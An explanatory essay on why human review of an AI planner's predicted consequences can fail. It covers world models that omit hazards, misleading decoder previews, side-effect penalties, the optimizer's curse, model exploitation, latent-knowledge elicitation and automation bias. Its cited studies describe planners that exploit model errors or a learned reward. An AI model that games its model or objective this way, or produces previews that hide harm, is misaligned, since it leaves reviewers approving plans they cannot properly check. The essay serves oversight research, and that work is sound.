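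A learned world model can leave out a cable lying on the floor, even though the cable is easy to predict, because features compete for limited space in the model. According to *Predictive Closure* (2026), the training goal favours the set of features whose present values carry the most mutual information about their next values. Suppose the cable appears in 2% of the training clips and never moves. Its presence now determines its presence a moment later, but this carries only 0.14 bits of information on average because the cable is nearly always absent. Wall colour, with four equally common colours that never change, carries 2 bits. If the two features are unrelated and the model has room for only one, it keeps the wall colour.

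*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) describes a similar bias toward things that change slowly, such as static backgrounds, over the faster movements that matter for a task. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example in which a planner had to move one ball to a target without hitting another. The distance between two internal states correlated with the position of the ball to avoid (0.40) but not with the position of the ball to move (−0.0008). A planner that measures progress by this distance cannot detect whether its own ball is getting closer to the target.

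The table shows how each training goal could lose the cable.

| Training goal | What helps a fact stay in the model | Why the cable may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image | It accounts for many pixel errors | It covers few pixels |
| Predict reward and value | It changes the expected score | Nobody deducted points for unplugging things |
| Predict features | It is informative about what comes next | It is rare in the training videos |

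Engineers can also train a world model to predict both images and rewards, as DreamerV3 does. Such a model could represent a cable that reduced the reward, even though the cable is small.

### How a decoder turns features into a picture

A world model that reconstructs images already has a decoder, which can draw a preview. To get previews from MuZero or V-JEPA 2, someone has to add a decoder.

Assran and colleagues trained their decoder on video of a tabletop robot arm. It learned to reconstruct each frame from the features produced by V-JEPA 2's encoder, minimizing squared pixel error. The team then gave the decoder the features that V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of the model, predicted for future frames. An odd picture could come from the prediction or from the decoder, which had never received predicted features in training.

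The pictures were still informative. When the model predicted a movement with the gripper closed around a cup, the cup moved with the arm. When the gripper was open, the cup stayed where it was. By the last frame of one sequence, the predicted cup was slightly lower than the real one, which Assran and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate over successive steps. The background was blurry, partly because they chose a simple decoder to make the pictures more useful for analysing the model.

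Training on squared error normally produces blur. If the features are the same whether or not a cable is present, and a cable is present in 2% of the matching training frames, the decoder minimizes its error by drawing the average of those frames. That average shows a floor with a cable at 2% of its normal contrast, which is too faint to notice.

A generative decoder draws one sharp, plausible image instead of an average. With the same features, it would draw a clean floor about 98% of the time and a complete cable the other 2%, regardless of whether the real floor has one. A reviewer could ask for many samples to see how much they vary, but a single sharp image doesn't show that the features left the cable's presence uncertain.

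*RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a generative decoder to produce robot video. The world model can predict features five times a second, and the decoder expands them into 20 frames a second, so it generates three extra frames for every one the features describe. If a robot moving at half a metre a second snags a cable and frees itself between two predictions, the frames a reviewer sees for that interval come from what the decoder learned in training about how things generally move.

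Decoders can also put objects in the wrong place. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decoded predictions from two simulated tasks that included distractors, objects irrelevant to the task. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the decoded frames showed the block in the right place with a blurry rotation, but the distractors were almost completely missing. In the block-lifting task, the distractor blocks were missing or in the wrong place. According to the paper, the misplaced block was an artifact of the decoder. Ignoring these objects helps a planner focus on its task, but a reviewer can't tell from the decoded frames whether the arm will knock the distractors over.

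*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) says that the encoder, the prediction step and the decoder can each fail separately, and that an early error affects every later step. *IntPhys 2* (2025) found a possible encoding failure in Cosmos, NVIDIA's video model. When the model reconstructed an input video, a small ball disappeared while it was still visible in the original. The paper speculates that the software that compresses the video lost the ball because it was so small.

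Researchers have found some ways to tell these failures apart. *Valdi* (2026) trains a separate decoder for each world model on data collected with that model, so the decoder is familiar with its features. *LePlanner* (2026) measures how well each decoder rebuilds unfamiliar frames before using its pictures as evidence. In a simple simulated environment with two rooms, the reconstruction score was 54.8 decibels, a typical pixel error of less than half a brightness step out of 255. An error in a predicted picture there very probably comes from the world model. In the T-block task, the decoder could locate the block and the pusher, but the paper does not treat blur in the decoder's pictures as evidence about the world model.

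In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero's model together with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from the model's hidden states. They tested it on two board games and three Atari video games. The decoded Go stones were accurate for several steps ahead. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing, and in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoder could not draw the ball at all. Errors grew sharply beyond the five steps used in training. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, but it meant the experiment did not examine an ordinary MuZero. Training with a decoder encourages the model to keep visual details that an ordinary MuZero could discard, so an ordinary MuZero's hidden states may contain even less of the picture.

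### The cable and the side-effect penalty

Suppose the new robot's model tracks the parcel, the doorway, the furniture and the robot itself, but not the cable. The planner chooses the route along the windows. The predicted result shows the parcel on the reception desk, the door closed and the furniture where it was. In the real office, a wheel catches the cable, pulls the plug out of the wall and switches off the receptionist's computer.

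Unplugging the computer is a side effect, a change that the plan causes and the objective did not ask for. Engineers cannot list every such change in advance, so researchers have proposed general penalties. A simple version compares the predicted room after the plan with the predicted room if the robot had stayed where it was, and charges for each difference other than the delivery itself:

$$\text{total} = \text{route cost} + \lambda \sum_i d\left(\hat{f}_i^{\,\text{plan}},\ \hat{f}_i^{\,\text{no action}}\right)$$

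Here $\hat{f}_i$ is the predicted state of item $i$, $d$ is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. The planner searches for the lowest total. Suppose $\lambda$ is 50 points and the routes' point values are the same as before.

| | Route along the windows | Route between the desks |
|---|---|---|
| Route cost | 200 | 280 |
| Side effects in the model | None | None |
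| Total the planner compares | 200 | 280 |
| Side effects in the office | Cable pulled out, computer off | None |
| Total if the model included the cable and computer | 300 | 280 |

With an accurate model, the penalty would have led the planner to choose the route between the desks. Raising the penalty from 50 points to 5,000 doesn't help, because the model predicts no side effects and the total penalty is still zero. More sophisticated penalties, which count the tasks a plan makes impossible, also fail because the model predicts that the receptionist can still do everything she could before. A mathematical proof that the plan leaves the room intact would miss the damage too if it relied on the same model. Comparing thousands of routes adds to the danger, because routes over unrecorded cables score better than they should.

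The penalty is useful when the model represents something that the objective omits. For example, if the model tracks a vase that the objective doesn't mention, the penalty applies to plans that break it. The receptionist could also see the broken vase in the preview.

The preview is more misleading when the model includes the cable as part of the background. The training videos would probably show many cables lying still and very few caught in a wheel, so the model would predict that this one stays where it is. The penalty is again zero, and the preview shows the cable undisturbed after the robot has passed, which would reassure a reviewer who was worried about it. Comparing real photographs from before and after the delivery would reveal the damage, but only once the robot had done it.

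Results on generated video suggest that changes like this are difficult to predict. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested what happens when an object leaves the camera's view and comes back. Models did better with objects that had moved to a new place than with objects that had changed in place, which tended to drift and smear when they reappeared. The model that followed camera instructions best produced the worst version of the scene. The robot would briefly hide the cable as it drove over it, so its world model would also have to work out what had happened out of view.

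### How often prediction and outcome agreed

Assran and colleagues had a robot arm plan with Cosmos, a video model they had adapted to robot data, and compared the results with V-JEPA 2-AC. Both planners searched for actions whose predicted result was close to a goal photograph. With Cosmos, the arm reached a target position in 80% of trials, but it never grasped the cup, grasped a box in 20% of trials, and failed every time it tried to pick up either object and place it somewhere else. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it succeeded in 80% of the pick-and-place trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

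Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the Meta team was comparing its own model with a competitor's. Cosmos was so slow that the planner could try only 80 actions per round, compared with 800 for Meta's model, and it still took four minutes to choose a movement instead of 16 seconds. The gap may therefore reflect less searching as well as worse predictions. However, the failures came when the arm had to touch something, and contact is the part of a plan that a reviewer most needs to see correctly.

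Predictions can help a robot navigate without being accurate enough for a reviewer to rely on. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a navigation system collided with something in 18.05% of episodes when it made no predictions and in 13.45% when it predicted the near future in its own feature space. Decoders could also recover a map of occupied space from a single prediction 0.4 seconds ahead. The map's overlap with the true map, measured as the space both mark as occupied divided by the space either marks, was 34.81%. Maps decoded from four well-known image encoders scored lower, even though the encoders had access to the real future frame. But a map with so little overlap would be a poor basis for approving a route close to a staircase.

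More evidence comes from using video models to test robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each time the policy moves the simulated robot, the video model generates what the cameras would show next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran each of six policies through the same 90 sessions and used GPT-5 to judge from the generated videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

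A correlation between predicted and real success rates is weaker evidence than it seems for someone reviewing a single plan. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 real sessions, and the video model also predicts 45 successes. The rates match, but the model could have been right about all 90 sessions or wrong about all 90. A high correlation also does not require the rates to match, because predictions that were exactly half the real rates would have a correlation of 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and recommends using the results mainly to rank policies.

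A world model's errors can make a policy look worse or better than it is. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested eight versions of a robot policy in Veo, Google's video model, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. *DreamTrue* (2026) found the opposite error in its baseline models, which often showed failed grasps as successful. A line fitted to those baseline results implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The baseline's success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, and the paper's own model, trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced this to 7.08. The true outcomes in this test came from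 a physics simulator instead of real robots.

A pessimistic preview wastes time because people reject plans that would have worked, while an optimistic one might show the gripper holding a glass that it would actually drop.

The Gemini Robotics Team also reported that its video model had trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and that in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *MEND* (2026) describes similar errors, such as an object jumping across a room or a wall dissolving, in models that predict features, and finds that a few patches of the image accounted for a disproportionate share of the error. Most of such a picture is right, so a reviewer has little reason to doubt the small area that is wrong.

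These errors are also hard to measure. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) scores generated robot videos by rebuilding the scene in 3D and checking where the objects are. Real footage scores a perfect 2.0 before the 3D step and 0.64 after it, so much of the apparent error comes from the measuring method. The paper still concludes that a video can look plausible even when important objects are in the wrong places.

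### Testing for safety inside a video model

The Gemini Robotics Team used the same system to look for dangerous behaviour. It edited images of a robot's table to add hazards and generated videos of what the policy would do. In the videos, when told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without removing a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

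These tests support the idea that a generated preview can expose a bad plan, but they checked only cases where the video showed something dangerous. The team did not report how often the policy acted unsafely on the real robot after a video that showed nothing wrong, which is the figure that matters for hazards the world model doesn't represent. The test was also easier because an AI model kept only scenes with a hazard in the opening image, so every video started with the knife, the hot object or the hand already in view.

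Deliberately searching for failures may help. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures that the user has described in words, then favours actions that remain safe even in those predicted futures. According to the paper, this reveals safety-critical failures that ordinary predictions may miss. In the office, an engineer could ask for a future in which the robot's wheel catches a cable. But the engineer would have to think of cables first, and the video model would need to have learned something about them.

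### LeCun's design and the idea of inspecting consequences

These experiments bear on a broader proposal for overseeing general AI planners, in which people would inspect a plan's predicted consequences before approving it. The proposal fits a design by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whose slides divide an autonomous AI into modules (LeCun, 2022). The perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, the cost module computes "discomfort", and the actor looks for the best sequence of actions. A configurator prepares the other modules for the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, each built so that a computer can work out how a small change in its input would alter the objective.

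Such a system is appealing for safety because it predicts the consequences of its actions before it takes them. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) described the aim as systems that can reason and plan but are "steerable and safe". Engineers would steer the system mainly by changing its cost function, and a person could also check the predicted states. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* considers what the design would mean for safety research if the first AI powerful enough to transform society used it.

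Both checks get their information from the world model. A cost term for injuring people penalizes only injuries that the model predicts, just as the side-effect penalty applies only to cables that the model includes. A human reviewer has common sense about what matters, which the cost may lack, but sees the same predicted state.

V-JEPA 2 does have one advantage over MuZero for this purpose. Its encoder learned from general video without a score, so the information it keeps does not depend on a particular task's objective. The prediction could still include a consequence that the engineers forgot to put in the cost function, and a reviewer might notice it there.

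LeCun has kept the main elements of the plan. In a talk in Paris that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called the goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence" and described systems that learn world models from sensory input, have consistent memory and plan actions to fulfil an objective. V-JEPA 2-AC is a working example on a small scale. Its planner chooses actions $a_{1:T}$ to minimize

$$\left\| P(a_{1:T};\ s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

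where $s_k$ is the arm's position, $z_k$ holds the features of the current camera image and $z_g$ the features of a goal photograph. Since the goal photograph shows the whole scene, the formula also penalizes plans that disturb other objects, provided the features include those objects and the model predicts the disturbance.

A reviewer could inspect very little in this system. Assran and colleagues had the planner look only one step ahead and limited each step to about 13 centimetres of movement. For a pick-and-place task, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and gave the robot up to 18 steps. A person approving each prediction would see a series of short movements, and the only pictures of the overall plan would be the supplied photographs. Looking further ahead would give a more useful preview, but errors accumulate with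 each added step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

### When the model holds the fact and the picture omits it

Sometimes the model represents a fact that the preview leaves out. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the predicted video shows a diamond still in place because the camera has been hacked, although the model represents the theft. Engineers could try to elicit this latent knowledge by training a second program, a reporter, to answer questions from the AI's internal state, but they can check its answers only in situations that people understand.

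Two different reporters could pass those checks equally well. One translates the internal state into an accurate answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and answers with that. They disagree only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases the engineers don't have the correct answers to train on.

A decoder trained on camera images behaves like the reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Training rewards it for drawing what the camera would record, so after the theft it would still draw the diamond in its place. A milder version of this problem could occur in the office if the delivery robot also measures how hard its motors are working, and its model uses this to represent a cable caught under a wheel, out of the camera's view. The decoder would draw an ordinary floor, even if the planner was already responding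 to the cable.

MuZero's missing ball in Breakout is probably an omission of this kind. The program chooses its moves from the hidden state, and the version with a decoder averaged 359 points a game. That would be very hard to do without responding to the ball, so the hidden state must contain something related to the ball's position, perhaps only where the paddle should go next, even though the decoder could not draw the ball.

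A probe, a small program trained to read one fact from the model's internal state, can test whether the model contains that fact. If the probe works on new cases, the fact is there. If it fails, the fact may be missing or stored in a form the probe cannot read. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, the probe results agreed with the pictures that lacked distractors, which suggests that the model itself had largely dropped the distractors.

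Research on eliciting latent knowledge could therefore help a reviewer see the Breakout ball or the cable under the wheel, but not a cable that has no effect on the model's internal state. Engineers also need labelled examples to train a probe, so someone has to think of cables before the probe can detect them. That person could have added cables to the training goal instead.

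## Why searching for the best plan favours the model's blind spots

The delivery robot's planner compared two routes, but many planners compare hundreds or thousands of candidate plans and show the reviewer only the winner. Plans that cross a hazard score badly and drop out if the model represents the hazard. Otherwise they aren't penalised, and they often beat the safe plans because driving over a step is shorter than driving round it. The winning plan is therefore more likely than an ordinary plan that looks clear to rest on an error in the model.

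### One plan out of a hundred

Suppose each candidate plan has a 10% chance of crossing a hazard and the model misses 5% of hazards. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 cross a hazard. The planner discards the 95 whose hazards the model represents. That leaves 905 plans that look clear, including 5 that cross a missed hazard. A reviewer who received one of the 905 at random would have a 5 in 905 chance, or about 0.55%, of getting a plan that crosses a hazard.

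Now suppose the planner generates 100 independent candidates and shows the one with the best score, and that a plan crossing a missed hazard always scores better than every safe plan. The planner then picks a hazardous plan whenever the 100 candidates include at least one. The chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10 \times 0.05)^{100} = 1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

The model is as accurate as before and the preview looks just as clear, but the risk is about 70 times higher. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one in each row.

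| Change | Chance that the chosen plan crosses a missed hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 10 candidates | 4.9% |
| 1,000 candidates | 99.3% |
| The model misses 1% of hazards | 9.5% |
| A missed shortcut beats the safe plans in only half of the searches that include one | 20% |
| The candidates are ten groups of ten near-copies that cross the same hazards | 4.9% |
| The model misses every hazard in 5% of buildings and none elsewhere | 5% |
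| Crossing a hazard has no effect on the score | 0.55% |

The 5% for buildings is not very reassuring, since in the affected buildings the planner picks a hazardous route almost every time, because nearly every set of 100 candidates includes one. The delivery robot resembles this case more than the original one, because its lidar passes above every low object on every sweep.

Near-copies also protect less than the table suggests. Many planners generate new candidates close to the best ones so far, so one plan that crosses a missing step and happens to score well can draw the rest of the search towards it.

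*Neural MP* (2024) describes a planner for a real robot arm that generates 100 candidate movements, checks each against a cloud of measured points, and runs one with the fewest predicted collisions. In one task, 25 of the 100 were clear, with no predicted collisions. The planner takes the first clear movement it finds, not the shortest. A movement that hits something missing from the cloud would still count as clear, but this rule doesn't favour it over other clear movements, so the risk should be closer to the 0.55% case.

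### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a general version of this result in decision theory. A person who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

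To prove this, let $V_i$ be the estimated value of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $a$ be the option with the highest estimated value and $b$ the option with the highest true value.

$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left-hand step holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right-hand step holds because no option has a higher estimate than $a$. Since the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

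The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then usually chosen, but it shrinks slowly as the differences grow. In their *Correction to* the article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that a simulation error had understated the disappointment. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the article. Errors that affect every option equally do less harm. If the robot underestimates its battery use by the same amount on every route, the ranking stays the same.

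The curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but it does not by itself make the choice a bad one. In the example with three worthless options, the person loses nothing by picking one over another. Because of the curse, the predicted outcome a reviewer sees on the screen will on average be better than the real one, even when the planner has chosen well.

Missed hazards are worse than ordinary random errors because the errors they cause are rare and very large. With ordinary random errors, the overestimate grows slowly as the search considers more candidates. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ candidates with independent errors of size $\sigma$, so going from 100 candidates to 9,000 raises it by about 40%. In the hazard example, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the risk from 39% to near certainty.

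Learned models seem to make rare, concentrated errors. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested three families of released world models on 26 Atari games. The models' errors in predicted score were concentrated at the few moments that earn a reward or end the game, such as a single contact between ball and paddle.

### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, researchers call the same problem model exploitation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a search for the highest predicted reward can lead to states and actions unlike anything in the training data, where the model predicts better results than the real world would give.

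*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has higher value in the model and the other has higher value in the real world. The paper proves that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it puts all the policies in their exact real-world order or gives them all the same value. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions. It shows only that such a pair exists. The difference between the two policies could be tiny, or a given planner might never encounter them, so experiments are needed to find out how often planners do.

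### When more searching makes the plan worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that use the cross-entropy method. The planner generates 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model scores best, generates 300 more like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator and compared the real result with the predicted one.

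In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. Over 148 problems, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling, but the real distance began to rise after round 11. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator it ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

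These failures would have been hard to spot in a preview. On the wall task, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. The model's own score separated failed plans from successful ones no better than chance.

Tian and colleagues traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. As a result, the model underestimated by half how far an action moved the agent, and the search found oversized actions that exploited this error. The usual accuracy test had not revealed the mistake. When the team retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%.

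Longer searches do not always do this much harm. The team tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. More searching can also help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), single plans for pushing a block succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a large one.

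To explain the difference, Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked whether the model scored that solution above the plans the planner had tried. On a block-pushing task, it did so in 17 of 20 failures, which means the planner had not found a good plan and more searching could help. On robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the planner's plans. The scoring rule worked well on images of the real outcome but was close to guessing on predicted images. In one case, the predicted image showed an open door, but the real door stayed half open.

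Several studies compare predicted and received reward directly. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) used a learned model to plan valve settings for a benchmark chemical reactor. The process departed widely from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit. *Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found only small differences between predicted and received reward when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that this was because of short predictions and constant replanning. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted reward exceeded received reward by about 2.1 for 10-step plans and about 2.5 for 30-step plans. The gap was nearly the same for every planner, so the overestimate came mostly from how the team had trained the model's estimate of future reward.

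Searching for the best plan can also exploit a flawed objective, but a preview can show the resulting failure. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had robots plan in an accurate simulator with a reward learned from people's preferences. When the reward was learned from one author's labels, anything more than gentle searching left a drawer shut in all 20 runs, although a policy that copied demonstrations opened it every time. A preview from that simulator would have shown the drawer staying shut, so a reviewer could have refused the plan.

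### Shorter plans

Errors build up over a long prediction, so one reply is to predict only a few steps ahead. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) made this approach popular by training policies on many short predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out how long a plan can safely be. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the safe horizon in steps is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

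Here $\delta$ is the largest error the model makes anywhere in its probabilities for what happens next, and $\varepsilon$ is how large a wrong ranking the designer will tolerate. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta$ is 1% and 101 steps when $\delta$ is 0.01%. But if the model is certain that the floor is flat at a spot where the robot is actually certain to fall, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 2 steps, so the guarantee nearly disappears for the errors that a preview hides.

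Short predictions also make planning harder when the goal is far away. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked 5 steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Checking and replanning after every step raised this to 30%, while looking 30 steps ahead without any checks gave 36%. Replanning helps after a recoverable mistake, such as a missed grasp, but not after a fall down the stairs. It also changes the plan after the receptionist has approved it, and she learns little about the route from a preview of the next half-metre.

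### Familiar actions

Another fix is to keep the plan close to actions the model has seen in training. Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded demonstrations that best fitted each robot-arm task and ran the result without consulting the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations. Bakshi and Bose limited how far their planner could move from the copied policy, based on how often its scores had been wrong. This was the safest fix they tested, but it kept only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's reward on two tasks and was cautious even where searching would have helped.

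The drawback is that the robot does little beyond what people have already shown it. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a bound on the model's error for the planner's first set of candidates, but notes that the bound no longer applies directly once the search starts refining them. Keeping each action within its usual range is not enough either. Tian and colleagues found that this raised success on the wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two others, because a series of ordinary actions can still add up to something the model mispredicts.

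For the delivery robot, driving forwards at walking pace is as familiar as an action can be. The danger comes from the floor.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

The planner can also lower a plan's score if it leads to predicted states unlike the training data. Boney and colleagues did this with a second network trained on past experience. On a simulated running robot, the average reward rose from 10,955 to 12,967, though results varied widely. However, the planner then avoids new situations even when they are harmless, so it collects less of the data that would improve the model. The second network also has errors, which a search could exploit, though Boney and colleagues argue that their type of network avoids this.

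Tian and colleagues tried a more specific penalty. A small network, trained on real movements, estimates which action would produce each predicted change, and the planner's score drops if its action differs from that estimate. Success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%, while planning time increased by less than 1%. The penalty brought no significant gain where the planner had few such failures to begin with, and on one block-pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%.

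Neither penalty would help with the step by the windows, because the planner computes both from a model that is the same whether or not the step is there. Some planners penalise disagreement between several models, but this can help only if the step changes the predictions of at least one of them.

### Learning from failures, or searching less

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that its world model predicted that a gripper would pick up a cube it had missed. Better search could not fix this, so the team ran the planner, recorded its failures and retrained the model on them. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) likewise recommends alternating between collecting data and training. This removes blind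 spots only after the robot has run into them, which is acceptable when it might drop a cube but not when it might injure a person on the stairs.

A planner can also take the first plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, as the robot-arm planner with 100 candidates does. In the invented example, this lowers the risk from 39% to about 0.55% with the same model. The drawback is a longer route or a slower movement.

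## How people read an empty display

Most of a plan preview is usually empty. An empty lane on a car's screen means that the software has found nothing to draw there, but a driver can easily take it to mean that the lane itself is empty. The two almost always coincide, so everyday driving gives people little reason to distinguish them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the receptionist has only the tablet to go on, approving a route over the step is neither kind of error, because she has no other evidence to neglect. Experiments on omission therefore give people a second source of information, such as a gauge, an X-ray film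 or a window, and count how often they use it when the aid flags nothing.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

People trust a smoke alarm in two ways. They get up and look when it sounds, which human-factors researchers call compliance, and they go to sleep without checking the kitchen when it is quiet, which the researchers call reliance. After enough false alarms from burnt toast, people stop getting up. They would doubt a quiet alarm only if it had missed a fire, which most households never experience.

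Someone who responds to a warning soon finds out whether it was right, but people rarely get to check whether an empty display was right. In the invented road figures, one stretch in 1,000 contains a hazard and the model misses 5% of hazards in clear air. A driver who has passed 5,000 stretches that the screen showed as clear has a 78% chance of never having met a missed hazard. If the model missed 20% of hazards, the chance would still be 37%. Meeting no missed hazards is only about twice as likely with the better model.

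Only about five hazards come up over that distance, and only those five test whether the model misses things. The record feels like stronger evidence than it is because the driver remembers 5,000 clear displays that turned out to be right. On the empty stretches, a screen connected to nothing would have looked the same. The officers of the Royal Majesty had likewise seen years of good GPS positions before the antenna cable came loose.

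Relying on an empty display is often sensible, because it is rarely wrong and few drivers could watch every stretch of road as closely as they would with the screen off. The experiments measure how much worse drivers do because of this habit in the few cases where the empty display is wrong.

### Six events that the aid did not announce

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft for them. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

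Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

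The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The report's discussion says that students with the aid caught 65% of the six, which doesn't match its own averages.)

Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events. The aid did not improve students' joystick scores, so it isn't clear that the attention they saved went to anything useful.

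Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Someone who looked only at these totals would have recommended the aid and missed the new kind of error.

If a model misses 5% of hazards and an alert person misses 3%, a designer might calculate that the two together miss 0.15%, assuming that people watch as carefully with the aid as without it. The table applies Skitka's rates to 1,000 hazards. Its second column assumes that dirt on a sensor raises the model's miss rate to 60% without affecting the person's own view.

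| | Clean sensor | Dirty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the model misses | 50 | 600 |
| Of those, missed by a person as alert as students without the aid | 1.5 | 18 |
| Of those, missed by a person like the students with the aid | 20 | 244 |
| Hazards missed by a person with no aid at all | 30 | 30 |

With a clean sensor, the aid still helps, but far less than the designer expects. With a dirty sensor, the person would do much better with the screen off. The aid stops helping once the model misses more than about 7% of hazards.

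The calculation assumes that the person responds to every hazard the model shows and that nothing alerts them to the dirt. Laboratory rates may not apply on a road. Still, the table shows why a reviewer's skill without the preview poorly predicts the same reviewer's skill with it.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Professionals have made similar errors in breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that a film reader should examine. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studies how readers behave when the software misses a cancer. The researchers chose 60 cases, half of them with cancer, on which the software had performed unusually badly. Of the 30 cancer cases, it had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places in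 11, and left 9 with no marks.

Twenty film readers from British screening centres studied the films along with the software's marks and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. The readers found so few of the cancers that the researchers suspected the cases were too hard. The researchers therefore asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

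| Type of case | With the software's marks | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

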